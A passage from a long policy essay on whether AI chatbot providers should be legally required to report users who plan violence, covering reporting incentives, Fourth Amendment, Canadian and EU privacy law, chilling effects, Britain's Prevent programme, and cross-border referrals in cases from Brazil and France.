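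If the provider in the worked example hired so few reviewers that they read only one flagged conversation in ten, it would report about 10 plotters and 120 innocent people, and miss the other 110 plotters. Its reports would be as accurate as before, so the police would have no reason to suspect a problem. The provider would still be obeying the law, because nobody at the company would know about the plotters in the unread conversations.

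A company could remain unaware of disturbing conversations without acting in bad faith, because it has only a small budget for finding them. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that in 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. Nothing suggests that the company was avoiding the knowledge on purpose. It had other priorities, and its staff did not see how many disturbing conversations there were. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with such material.

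In *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, Lior proposes a narrow duty that would leave this incentive in place, because it would apply only after a person had reviewed the flagged conversation. The negligence standard, which makes a company liable for what it should have known, would close this gap. But it would also bring back the fear that leads to defensive reporting, since a company can never be sure what a court will think it should have noticed.

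A law could reduce both problems by separating the duty to review from the duty to report. Providers above a certain size would have to read their most serious alerts within, say, a day, and a regulator could fine them for unread alerts, which are easy to count. The penalty for misjudging an alert they had read could then be much lower. But a provider could set its software to raise fewer alerts, so the regulator would need to test the software with sample conversations, as bank examiners test whether a bank's software catches suspicious payments.

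### Remedies for over-reporting

A narrow trigger is the simplest remedy, but it has the most obvious drawback. If providers had to report only users who named a target and appeared to have a weapon, they would report far fewer innocent people. But such a rule would probably not have covered the Tumbler Ridge attacker, whose case prompted the debate.

Takáts's own remedies were lower fines, a fine-free period for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. The fee is the least intuitive, but it works in theory because every weak report makes the useful ones harder to find, and the fee makes the company pay for that. If missing an attacker cost a provider $10 million, not reporting an alert that careful reviewers would dismiss would cost it about $900 on average, so a slightly higher fee would stop it from reporting those alerts. The fee would not discourage the reports that careful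 reviewers would make, because about 1 in 13 of those concerns a real plotter, and not reporting one would cost about $750,000 on average.

In practice nobody knows these rates, so the government would have to guess the fee. Takáts also suggested returning the money to the industry, which would answer the complaint that fees are a tax. But after an attack, a minister would still have to explain why the law charged a company for warning the police. A fee might be defensible for large providers that report thousands of people, but OpenAI makes two referrals a day, so over-reporting is not yet a problem there.

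A safe harbour for reasonable decisions not to report looks more promising. The usual safe harbour covers only companies that report, which encourages more reports. This one would protect a provider that did not report if a trained reviewer had read the conversation, considered the relevant warning signs and recorded a sensible reason for the decision. It suits AI providers better than banks because the conversation remains available as evidence. It would also affect how often reviewers clear innocent people, which makes a large difference in the worked example.

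Such a rule could excuse a company that makes bad decisions but documents them well. OpenAI's lawyers, for example, could have written a plausible reason for not calling the police in June 2025. A stricter version would withdraw the protection if managers overruled reviewers who wanted to report, as OpenAI's leaders reportedly did. That would give reviewers more influence, but a company might respond by hiring reviewers who seldom recommend calling the police.

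Feedback from the police would help reviewers learn which conversations mattered. Gara and colleagues cite a comparison in which the Netherlands, whose supervisors relied on educating banks, got more informative reports after a reform, while the United States, which relied on harsh sanctions, only got more reports. They also cite a Malaysian study in which showing banks that their reports were useful improved compliance. The two countries differ in too many ways for the first comparison to show much, but giving feedback takes little effort and is hard to object to. Reviewers would learn slowly from feedback about violence, though. If OpenAI made 15 referrals a week and 1 in 13 concerned a real plotter, its reviewers would learn of about one confirmed plotter a week, and the police often can't tell whether a person they visited ever intended violence.

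A triage body would save the police work, but strangers would still read the conversations of the people whom providers report. The body would help little if, as Diab expects, its assessors saw only fragments of conversation. Suppose instead that they could check gun licences and earlier police calls, and that this let them pass on 90 percent of the plotters and clear 95 percent of the innocent people. They would then pass on about 87 plotters and 60 innocent people from the careful reviewers' reports, and about 96 plotters and 600 innocent people from the frightened reviewers' reports. They would have to read more than nine times as many conversations from the frightened reviewers.

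## Privacy, free expression and protection from unlawful searches

Reports about harmless people take up police time and give the state access to their private conversations. Constitutions restrict how governments obtain such conversations, but most of those restrictions do not apply to companies. OpenAI can scan its users' chats under terms they accept. If a law required it to report what it found, a defendant could argue that the company was searching on the government's behalf.

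### The private-search rule

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so officers usually need a warrant to read someone's private messages. It binds the government and anyone acting as its agent. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged package, found bags of white powder and called federal drug agents, who looked inside without a warrant. The Supreme Court allowed this because the agents learned nothing that the employees had not already found. Under this private-search rule, police may repeat a private party's search but need a warrant to go further.

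A company that acts as the government's agent gets no benefit from the rule. Every federal appeals court that has considered the matter has treated companies that report child abuse images as private parties, as Park (2025), in *Digital Dog Sniffers*, explains. The main reason is the clause in section 2258A that leaves them free not to search. "Mandated reporting is different than mandated searching," the Ninth Circuit wrote in 2022. (Each circuit is a region with its own appeals court, whose rulings bind only that region.)

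By contrast, the Tenth Circuit treated NCMEC, which receives the reports, as part of the government under the Fourth Amendment in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016). AOL's filter had matched a known abuse image to one of four images attached to an email. AOL forwarded the email, and a NCMEC analyst opened it and viewed all four attachments. Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote that NCMEC was governmental because Congress had given it law-enforcement powers that no private person has, and that it would count as the government's agent even if it were private. Because the analyst had seen more than AOL had, the court found that NCMEC had carried out its own search. A triage body with access to police records would almost certainly count as governmental on this reasoning. Its assessors could read what a provider's reviewers had read, but would normally need a warrant for the rest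 of the account.

Five years later, in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit threw out Luke Wilson's conviction. Google's software had matched four of his email attachments with images that its employees had previously classified as abuse. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened Wilson's copies, but an officer in San Diego did, without a warrant, and used descriptions of them to obtain warrants for Wilson's email account and home. The court found that the officer was the first person to view these files and that he learned more from them than from Google's report, which gave only a category for the images. A California state court had already upheld the same search in a separate case against Wilson.

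Federal appeals courts are now evenly divided over exact matches. The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits require a warrant when only software has checked the file, while the Fifth and Sixth do not. In July, the Eleventh Circuit sided with the Fifth and Sixth in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026), reasoning that the officer's look at the file revealed nothing important that the match had not. Later that month, in *United States v. Johnson* (2026), the D.C. Circuit considered software that also flags altered copies. The judges knew of no court that had applied the private-search rule to an inexact match, and they declined to do so. A Wisconsin man, Michael Gasper, has asked the Supreme Court to resolve the dispute, and the justices scheduled his petition for discussion in September, according to the docket in *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026).

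Defendants who win this argument often stay in prison because courts admit the evidence anyway. The D.C. Circuit assumed that the detective needed a warrant, but admitted the evidence because he later relied in good faith on a magistrate's view that he did not need one. Ackerman lost his second appeal in 2020 for a similar reason. In *United States v. Lowers*, a March 2026 Fourth Circuit case, the first look was unlawful but evidence police found afterwards was still admissible, according to a summary by the Defender Services Office.

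OpenAI's current process fits the rule well because a trained reviewer reads the conversation before the company refers it, and the courts agree that an officer may look at what an employee has already viewed. A law that encouraged companies to forward unread alerts, as the British committee in the Rigby case suggested, would produce reports that many American officers could not open without a warrant. A classifier's rating of a message as violent is much weaker evidence of its contents than even an inexact match.

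All this assumes that the Fourth Amendment covers chatbot conversations, which is still an open question, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*. Older rulings held that people lose protection for information they give to a bank or phone company, so compulsory bank reports raise few Fourth Amendment problems. The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed that rule in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police had obtained Google's location records for phones near a robbed credit union, and the Court held, six to three, that this was a search. It compared the records to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

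A government lawyer could reply that an email company carries messages to other people, whereas a ChatGPT user writes to the company's own system. That difference is real, but the user wants a reply from the model and does not expect an employee or a detective to read the exchange. Terms of service may be the greater threat to users' protection. According to the petition in *Blocker v. United States* (2026), the Seventh Circuit held in May 2026, weeks before *Chatrie*, that the petitioner had given up his Fourth Amendment rights in stored files by accepting terms that let the company review and disclose them. AI providers use similar terms. If the ruling survives, officers in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin may face few constitutional limits on reading the chats that providers refer to them.

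### What would change if a law required monitoring

A duty to search would remove the main reason companies count as private. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railways to test some employees for drugs and allowed them to test others. The Supreme Court treated even the optional tests as government searches because the government had encouraged and endorsed them. It still upheld all the tests as a reasonable way to keep trains safe. But in 2001 it rejected a scheme in which a public hospital in Charleston, South Carolina, tested pregnant patients for cocaine and passed positive results to the police. It did so because the scheme's immediate aim was to gather evidence of crime.

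A law that made OpenAI scan every conversation and report to the police would resemble the Charleston scheme more than the railway one. Judges could then exclude the conversation from evidence, and perhaps whatever the police found because of it. Officers could still act on the report to stop an attack, since they may enter a home without a warrant in an emergency, but the prosecution of the attacker might then fail.

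The Cooper Davis Act, a Senate bill of 2023 that expired in January 2025, would have tested how far a legislature can pressure companies to search without ordering them to. It would have required online companies to report fentanyl and certain other drug crimes to the Drug Enforcement Administration, and failing to report would have been a crime. Companies would not have had to scan for these crimes, but they could not "deliberately blind" themselves to obvious violations. Park expected the bill to push companies into large-scale scanning, partly because they would report straight to federal agents, but she thought courts would probably continue to treat them as private actors.

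The Project for Privacy & Surveillance Accountability (2026), a campaign group supporting Gasper, argues that the existing fines of up to $1 million for not reporting child abuse images already coerce companies into scanning. Courts have answered that a company that never scans never acquires the knowledge that triggers a fine. That answer would be less convincing for an AI law that required providers to read serious alerts within a day and let a regulator test their software. Such rules would stop providers from avoiding knowledge, but they would also make the duty more like a compulsory search. Legislators could reduce that risk by requiring review only of alerts raised by a company's own system and letting each company decide whether to have one, but providers that scan nothing would then not be covered.

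### The Canadian Charter

Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable search or seizure, and a private search does not necessarily remove that protection. In *R. v. Buhay* (2003), security guards at a Winnipeg bus depot smelled marijuana, opened a rented locker and called the police, who took a bag from it without a warrant. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the guards were not agents of the state, but that the renter still had a right to privacy from the police, so the officers had needed a warrant. The court also ruled in 2014 that police generally need a judge's permission to identify the person using an IP address, and in 2024 that they need it to obtain the address itself.

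A legal duty to report would raise a Charter question even if a court accepted that the provider scanned conversations for its own reasons, because the state would be using a statute to obtain them. The statute would have to be reasonable. A duty limited to imminent threats to life would probably meet that standard, since the intrusion is small compared with the harm it might prevent. A duty to report any suspected support for terrorism would be much easier to challenge.

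Bill C-34 mostly avoids this problem by leaving referrals voluntary. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, writing in the Epoch Times, argues that the bill's fines would still push companies into giving the police messages that officers would otherwise need a judge's permission to read. His argument is stronger for monitoring than for referrals, because the bill requires chatbots to interrupt users who express violent intentions but does not penalize companies for not calling the police. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* supports regulating chatbots but warns that putting reporting first raises Charter concerns and neglects how companies design them.

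### The European ban on general monitoring

EU law forbids member states to impose a general duty on online intermediaries to monitor content or actively look for signs of illegal activity. The ban dates from 2000 and is now in Article 8 of the Digital Services Act. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), the EU Court of Justice applied it to a Belgian order that would have made an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music. In 2019 the court allowed a narrower order, ruling that an Austrian court could make Facebook remove posts equivalent to one it had already found defamatory, as long as Facebook did not have to assess the content independently. On this reasoning, a state might require hosting services to match files against a list of known propaganda videos, but it could not make them search every conversation for signs of violence, because that would require a fresh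 judgement each time.

It is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as an intermediary, but the EU Court of Justice's rulings on bulk data don't depend on this because they rest on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the court struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for at least six months. In 2016 it applied similar limits to national laws. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed such record-keeping in response to a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, provided that the measure is temporary and a court or independent body can review it. These cases concerned records of who contacted whom and where. The court is stricter about content, and held in 2015 that giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence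 of the right to privacy.

The ruling closest to the AI question is *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), on software that checks airline passengers for signs of terrorism or serious crime. The court noted that at least five out of six people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be false matches when a person checked. It upheld the system only with strict limits, including human review of every match and criteria that officials set in advance. It ruled out self-learning systems that change their criteria without human control. A provider could freeze its classifier after training, but it might still be unable to explain to a user why the software flagged him, a problem that also worried the court.

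In 2022 the European Commission proposed orders that would compel services to scan private messages for child abuse. The legal service of the Council, which represents the member states, warned the following year that this could violate the essence of privacy, and in November 2025 the governments dropped compulsory scanning from their negotiating position. Governments that could not agree to require scanning for images that are always illegal are unlikely to require it for ambiguous text about violence. The existing duty under Article 18 to report what a host already suspects fits the case law much better than compulsory scanning does.

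### Would people stop confiding in chatbots?

People may not ask a question if they expect the police to read it. The best-known evidence of such chilling effects comes from studies of internet use before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how widely the US National Security Agency monitored the internet. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from early 2012 to mid-2014. Views fell by almost 30 percent after the revelations, and the earlier upward trend turned downward. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries and found that people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Both studies have the strength of measuring behaviour rather than opinions, but neither can fully rule out other causes, such as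 changes in the news.

Experiments can isolate the effect of surveillance on speech, but they use artificial situations. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about American air strikes and reminded some of them that the government monitors the internet. The reminder mainly discouraged speech among people who thought surveillance was justified and believed their own opinion was unpopular. In a 2013 survey of about 520 American writers by PEN America, which campaigns for free expression, 16 percent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance. Writers who were already worried about surveillance may have been more likely to reply.

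People tell chatbots things that they would rarely type into a search box. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 analysis by OpenAI and academic economists, classed 1.9 percent of messages as about relationships and personal reflection, or roughly 340 million of the about 18 billion messages users were then sending each week. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 13 percent had used chatbots for mental-health advice. Most of those users said it had helped.

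None of these numbers measures how many users a reporting duty would deter. More than a billion people a week still use ChatGPT after months of publicity about OpenAI's referrals, so a duty is unlikely to drive away large numbers of users. But they could keep using it and avoid sensitive subjects, which a user count would not reveal. Police can already get many conversations more easily by asking to search people's phones. Michael Price, of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told the Washington Post that most people agree to these searches, according to TechSpot.

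The effect would also differ between users. A novelist writing about a bombing can do the research in a library or make the scene vaguer. A journalist who translates Islamic State statements, or a researcher who collects them, has to work with the material that a classifier is built to detect, and may have promised sources confidentiality. Verified accounts for such work would reduce mistaken reports, but they would also give the provider a list of people who study terrorism. Some of these people would prefer to run a downloaded model, and the provider would then be unable to see their work.

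People who are frightened by their own violent thoughts have the most to lose from a reporting duty. Many never act on those thoughts, and telling someone may be the first step towards treatment. Griffin Edwards's *Doing Their Duty* (2014) compared American states before and after they adopted *Tarasoff* rules, which govern therapists' duty to warn about dangerous patients, and estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by 5 percent. Edwards suggested that patients may hide violent thoughts and that therapists may avoid dangerous patients. The estimate looks too large to take literally, since psychiatric patients commit only a small share of homicides, but his explanation is plausible. If users similarly stopped confiding in chatbots, they would lose any help the chatbots gave, and providers would miss warnings of violence.

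OpenAI used a related argument to defend its high threshold, telling the Canadian technology site BetaKit that too much enforcement can distress young people and their families (*OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). In The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence, is there a duty to warn?* (2026), a former employee named Marple said the company was also reluctant to volunteer evidence that reflected badly on its product. The two explanations are compatible. A narrow, published trigger for reporting would help with the distress, because users could know in advance that describing a violent thought would not be enough for a report.

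### Unequal effects and the Prevent programme

Under Britain's Prevent programme, schools, hospitals and local councils have had a legal duty since 2015 to help stop people from being drawn into terrorism. Staff refer people they are worried about, the police assess the referrals, and a local panel may offer support such as mentoring, which the person can decline. Like the users an AI provider might report, most people referred have committed no crime.

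Early Prevent referrals fell heavily on Muslims, who make up about 6.5 percent of the population of England and Wales. In the year to March 2016, 65 percent of some 7,600 referrals concerned Islamist extremism. Medact, a health workers' group that opposes Prevent in hospitals, obtained figures from NHS trusts and reported in 2020 that the trusts referred Muslims about eight times as often as other people. The trusts that answered may not have been typical, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

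The balance has since changed. Of 8,778 referrals in the year to March 2025, 10 percent concerned Islamist extremism, 21 percent the extreme right and 56 percent no identified ideology. But staff still referred Muslims at a higher rate. If all the Islamist cases and none of the others involved Muslims, staff referred about 22 of every 100,000 Muslims and 14 of every 100,000 non-Muslims. The true gap is probably wider, because some of the other cases must also have involved Muslims.

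Defenders of Prevent compare the mix of referrals with the terrorist threat rather than with the population. William Shawcross, who reviewed the programme for the government in 2023, noted that Islamist cases made up about 80 percent of counter-terrorism police investigations but only 22 percent of referrals in 2020–21. He concluded that staff were too hesitant about Islamism. Several rights groups and Muslim organisations had boycotted his review because of his earlier remarks about Islam. His comparison helps show where the danger lies, but it does not address the complaint of an innocent person whom a teacher refers because of his religion. Only about one referral in six led to support from a panel in 2024–25, so the burden of mistaken referrals matters as much as the distribution of real cases. Officials also dismiss people who are dangerous. Teachers referred Axel Rudakubana to Prevent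 three times before he murdered three girls in Southport in 2024, and officials closed his case each time, partly because he had no clear ideology.

An AI provider could repeat these errors on a larger scale. BSR, a consultancy commissioned by Meta, found in 2022 that the company had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content during the 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. A provider whose software handles Arabic, Urdu or Somali badly would flag more innocent speakers of those languages for review, and its reviewers might not read the languages either. Providers do not usually know a user's religion, so they cannot count referrals by faith, but an auditor could give the system pairs of conversations that differ only in names or language and check whether it flags one version more often. Such a test would be cheap and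 would reveal nothing about any real user.

### Safeguards and what they cost an investigation

The most familiar safeguard is to require police to get a warrant for anything beyond what the provider's reviewer read. This hinders police little when the evidence is good. Gorsuch wrote in *Ackerman* that police "will struggle not at all" to obtain warrants in such cases, as Courthouse News reported. The requirement might stop an inquiry based on a vague conversation, as it is meant to, because a judge may not find probable cause.

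Notifying people afterwards would let them know that a provider had reported them. American judges must normally notify the targets of a wiretap within 90 days of its end, but can postpone this for good reason. Canada's private-sector privacy law requires a company that discloses information because of an emergency threatening someone's life to tell the person the information is about, in writing and without delay. The company can avoid this by relying on another clause, which covers suspected crimes. Notifying a lone user whom the police have cleared would do almost no harm to an investigation. If the police are investigating a group, notifying one member could warn the others, so a judge would need the power to delay notice, perhaps for years.

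Deleting old records limits how long a mistaken report can affect someone. In 2020 the High Court in London ruled that the Metropolitan Police had unlawfully kept a boy's record for years after officers had closed his case. His school had referred him to Prevent when he was 11. But old records can become useful. A rule requiring OpenAI to erase closed cases after six months would have destroyed the Tumbler Ridge conversations before the attack, while a limit of about two years would have kept them. The limit could be shorter when the police find that a report was a misunderstanding.

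Allowing an appeal carries little risk once the police have finished, and it would have helped Mark, the San Francisco father who lost his Google account. During an investigation the risk is greater, because a provider that explains its decision may reveal that it has reported the user to the police. The provider could hear appeals against the account closure immediately and not mention the report until it is due to notify the user.

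Audits take staff time but hardly affect individual cases. Canada's privacy commissioner regularly reviews FINTRAC, and past audits found that the agency held reports it should never have received or kept. Customers could not have discovered this because the reports were secret. Auditors of AI referrals would need to read a sample of conversations, including some that reviewers had decided not to report, so more strangers would see users' conversations.

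Limits on reusing reported conversations have the greatest drawbacks, but without them officials could use a conversation reported as a threat to life to investigate drugs, immigration or a protest. A court opinion that the US government released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of a foreign-intelligence database, some of them about people at protests. A strict limit would stop officers who are checking a threat from using any evidence they find of an unrelated crime, and few legislators would defend that if the crime were child abuse. Legislators could instead list the few serious offences for which reuse is lawful and require a judge's approval each time. Police would lose some minor cases, but users could mention an illegal drug or an expired visa to a chatbot without fearing that a mistaken report about violence would lead officials to investigate them for it.

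## Which country's authorities receive a report

OpenAI is an American company, but most people who use ChatGPT live outside the United States. When the company decides that one of them is dangerous, it must choose which country's police to tell, and one country's law may forbid a report that another's requires. In June 2026 OpenAI reported a man in Brazil, and the report passed through the FBI and Brazil's justice ministry before the local police arrested him.

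### The Brazilian case

The man, a 36-year-old from a rural part of the state of Espírito Santo, used ChatGPT as a kind of diary. According to Correio Braziliense's *IA leva homem à prisão por tramar assassinato* (2026), he wrote that he intended to hire a gunman to kill his eight-year-old son and so avoid paying child support. He also mentioned attacking schools, churches and public officials.

OpenAI gave the records to the FBI, which sent them to the CyberLab, a cybercrime unit in the justice ministry. The CyberLab passed the case to the state's civil police, who received it on 16 June. Officers arrested the man on 19 June, the day before the date he had named. He admitted using the chatbot but denied that he meant to kill his son. The police seized his phone to find out whether he had hired anyone.

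The relay through the FBI worked with a day to spare. Neither OpenAI nor the police have given the date the FBI received the report, so it is impossible to tell how much time the relay added. The man had discussed the plan for two months, according to Rijo, who relied on another site's summary of BBC reporting. If OpenAI's review took up most of that time, reporting directly to Brazil would have saved little.

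Rijo adds that the man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. In the Florida cyberstalking case that OpenAI also cites as a success, the logs a deputy reviewed likewise contained only the suspect's messages, according to The Palm Beach Post, as quoted by The Daily Wire. The omission therefore seems to be OpenAI's practice and not a result of sending the report through the FBI.

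The chatbot's replies could help either side. They might show that it suggested the gunman, or that it told the man to stop and he carried on. OpenAI may leave them out to disclose as little as possible, or because they could embarrass the company. But OpenAI's own advice on reporting child abuse is to include enough of a conversation to make its meaning clear, and a law could require the same for threats.

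Brazilian police can ask OpenAI for the rest. OpenAI takes government requests through Kodex, an online portal open only to authorised officials, so a defence lawyer would have to go through a judge or look for the replies on the seized phone.

### Three possible recipients

In a French case from April 2026, it was harder to tell which country's authorities should receive a report. A 37-year-old man in Strasbourg had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an agent of the CIA, of Israel's Mossad or of the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence service. According to the aggregator Particle News, the FBI alerted France through Pharos, the French portal for reporting illegal online content, and a police tactical unit arrested him. The site reports that the FBI detected the exchange, though OpenAI probably told the FBI, as it did in the Brazilian case. Police found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped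 the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a psychiatric history, and doctors hospitalised him against his will after his release from custody.

The company was American, the user was in France, and the imagined victims worked for three different governments. A law could require such a report to go to any of these countries.

A report is usually most useful to the authorities in the user's country, because only the police there can check their own records and then visit the user the same day.

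Reporting to the company's own country is simpler for the provider, which always knows which country that is and can build a relationship with one agency. But the safety of the user and the victim then depends on whether that agency forwards the report promptly. Foreign users also have less protection in the company's country. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not cover a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. A Brazilian whose conversation reaches the FBI probably has little US constitutional protection against what agents do with it.

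Police in the target's country can protect the target but cannot arrest a user who lives abroad. They need the target's name and a description of the threat, but seldom the whole conversation.

Telling all three countries would be the surest way to reach someone who can act. It would also put the conversation in three sets of police files, and each force might assume that another was handling the case. A sensible rule would be to report to the user's country first, and also to the target's country when the provider knows of a particular victim there.

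This rule depends on knowing where the user is. A provider can usually work out the country from the IP address, unless the user has a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a computer elsewhere and may make a Canadian appear to be in the Netherlands. Phone numbers and payment cards show where someone opened an account, which may not be where they live now. When another company sends the messages through its own product, the provider may see only that company's server. O'Leary promised to direct Canadian users to local helplines "when a user's location is known", which implies that it sometimes isn't known. A law therefore needs a fallback recipient, such as the authorities in the provider's home country or Europol, as in Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act.

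### What American law lets a provider disclose

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that offer email or online storage to the public from disclosing the contents of their customers' communications. An emergency exception lets a company give the contents to a "governmental entity" if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The Act defines a governmental entity as an agency of the United States, a state or a local government, so the exception covers disclosure to the FBI but not to the Brazilian police.

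That definition may explain why OpenAI's report went to the FBI first, although the company may have found it easier to use a contact it already had. The exception allowed OpenAI to report, but nothing in the Act required it to.

The Act has a looser rule for names, IP addresses and other account records. It restricts companies only when they give these to American agencies, so a US company can give a user's name to a foreign police force more freely than to the FBI.

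Lawyers can argue either way about whether the Act covers chatbots. The Act protects communications held by a service that lets people send and receive messages. American courts have usually refused to treat a company as such a service just because customers write to it through its website. A ChatGPT user writes to OpenAI's own system, which is more like writing to an airline through its website than sending an email. The Act also protects material that a company stores or processes for customers, which describes ChatGPT better. But that protection applies only if the company may not look at the material for purposes other than storing or processing it, and AI providers' terms usually let them read conversations to enforce their rules.

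If the Act does not cover ChatGPT, OpenAI can send a conversation straight to the RCMP, subject to its own privacy policy and other laws. If the Act does apply, OpenAI could give account details but not conversations to the direct contacts that O'Leary promised Canada, unless it relied on another exception, such as user consent. O'Leary does not explain in her letter which view the company takes. Congress could settle the matter by extending the emergency exception to police forces in approved countries.

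### What European law lets a provider disclose

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal ground for every disclosure of personal data. A provider that voluntarily reports a threat to the police in a member state can usually rely on its "legitimate interests", and the regulation's preamble gives reporting possible crimes to the authorities as an example. A legal duty to report is a ground in itself, but only if it comes from EU or member-state law.

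Health information has stricter rules, and many people who alarm reviewers also write about their mental illness. One exception allows the use of health information to save a life, but only if the person it concerns is incapable of consenting, and most people who make threats can consent. Providers would have a safer legal basis if a reporting law explicitly permitted them to use this information.

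A provider needs a further legal ground to send a report outside Europe. Under Article 48, a foreign court order or official demand is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Without one, a provider can turn to Article 49, which allows transfers for important reasons of public interest recognised by EU or member-state law. Preventing a murder would qualify, but a provider that could tell the French police would find it hard to explain why it needed to tell the FBI instead. If Article 18 of the Digital Services Act covers ChatGPT, reporting the man in Strasbourg only to the FBI would not have met OpenAI's duty to inform the French authorities.

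### When one state demands a report that another forbids

Suppose Turkey passed a law requiring AI providers to report any Turkish citizen they suspected of supporting terrorism, wherever the person lived. Turkey treats the movement founded by the preacher Fethullah Gülen, which it blames for the 2016 coup attempt, as a terrorist organisation, but the European Union and the United States do not. Now suppose a Turkish teacher with asylum in Germany asks ChatGPT to edit a newsletter for a school linked to the movement, and OpenAI's software flags the conversation.

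Under the imagined law, OpenAI must give Turkey the teacher's name and messages. But OpenAI serves German users through an Irish subsidiary, so the GDPR applies. The Turkish duty doesn't count as a legal obligation under the GDPR, EU law recognises no public interest in reporting someone for editing a lawful newsletter, and nobody's life is in danger, so the disclosure would be illegal. The fine could reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT, the disclosure would probably break American law too.

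Turkey could still pressure OpenAI by fining it, blocking ChatGPT or detaining its local staff. In 2016, a Brazilian judge fined Facebook 1 million reais ($250,000) for not providing WhatsApp messages, and police later detained its executive Diego Dzodan, according to Fortune (2016). Facebook had said it had no key to decrypt the messages, so the dispute was over its technical ability rather than conflicting laws. Microsoft did face conflicting laws in Brazil at about the same time. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that Brazil had fined the company and criminally charged a local employee over data that US law barred it from disclosing.

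OpenAI would have to break one country's law or stop serving Turkey. It could probably defend refusing to file the report, since EU law protects the teacher and the danger to him is obvious, but its employees in Istanbul would bear the risk.

Judges can sometimes resolve conflicts between two countries' laws when a provider is ordered to hand over data. Under the EU's new rules on electronic evidence, a provider can object that another country's law forbids it to comply with an order, and a court then weighs the two countries' interests. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 has a comparable procedure for countries that have signed an agreement with the United States. Under a standing duty to report, the provider has no order to challenge, so it can raise the conflict only after it has broken the law by not reporting and been fined.

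If the teacher had instead threatened to stab a Turkish consul in Berlin, most of the conflict would disappear. OpenAI could lawfully tell the German police, who could protect the consul and decide what to tell Turkey. The Turkish law would still require a separate report unless it made an exception for such cases. Any state that creates a reporting duty could avoid the problem with two clauses, one accepting a report to the police where the user is and one excusing a provider when the law of the user's country forbids disclosure.

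### Channels between states

Once a provider has reported to the authorities in its own country, those authorities can pass the information abroad. Governments have several ways to do this, but some can be used only when another country has requested the information.

| Channel | Who deals with whom | Does it carry reports nobody asked for? |
|---|---|---|
| Police cooperation, including Interpol | Police forces | Yes |
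| Egmont Group | Financial intelligence units | Yes, on money laundering and terrorist financing |
| CLOUD Act agreements | Foreign authorities and US companies | No, only orders |
| EU e-evidence rules | Authorities in one member state and providers in another | No, only orders |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Governments | Yes, but companies have no duty to report |

Police cooperation is the fastest route, and the Brazilian report was sent this way. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty that binds Brazil and the United States, lets one country send information to another without being asked, and set conditions on its use. It doesn't require them to do so, and the FBI could have chosen not to pass on OpenAI's report. This discretion is a weakness when lives are at risk, but it would also let the FBI decline to send the Turkish teacher's newsletter to the Turkish authorities.

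A formal request for evidence takes much longer. A review group appointed by President Barack Obama found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer other countries' requests for online records. Police in Espírito Santo had three days between the tip and the arrest, so they could not have waited for a formal request. A prosecutor might still use one later to obtain ChatGPT's replies in a form that a court will accept.

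The Egmont Group, which FIUs founded in 1995, has more than 170 members and is the closest thing to a worldwide system for passing on suspicions. Under its principles, members should share information on request and on their own initiative. A unit that receives a report may use it only for the purpose the sender shared it for, and needs the sender's consent before giving it to the police. The sender may refuse if passing the report on would harm a criminal investigation, be clearly disproportionate to a person's legitimate interests, or conflict with fundamental principles of the sender's national law. Members may also refuse to deal with a unit that cannot protect what it receives. In 2017 the group suspended Nigeria over its unit's lack of independence and its handling of confidential information, and readmitted it in 2018 after Nigeria made the unit autonomous.

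An AI reporting system could copy these rules. A triage body in the provider's or the user's country could receive reports first and refuse to pass them to a foreign police force that had misused earlier ones. A company that reports directly to that force is much less free to refuse, because the foreign government can punish it.

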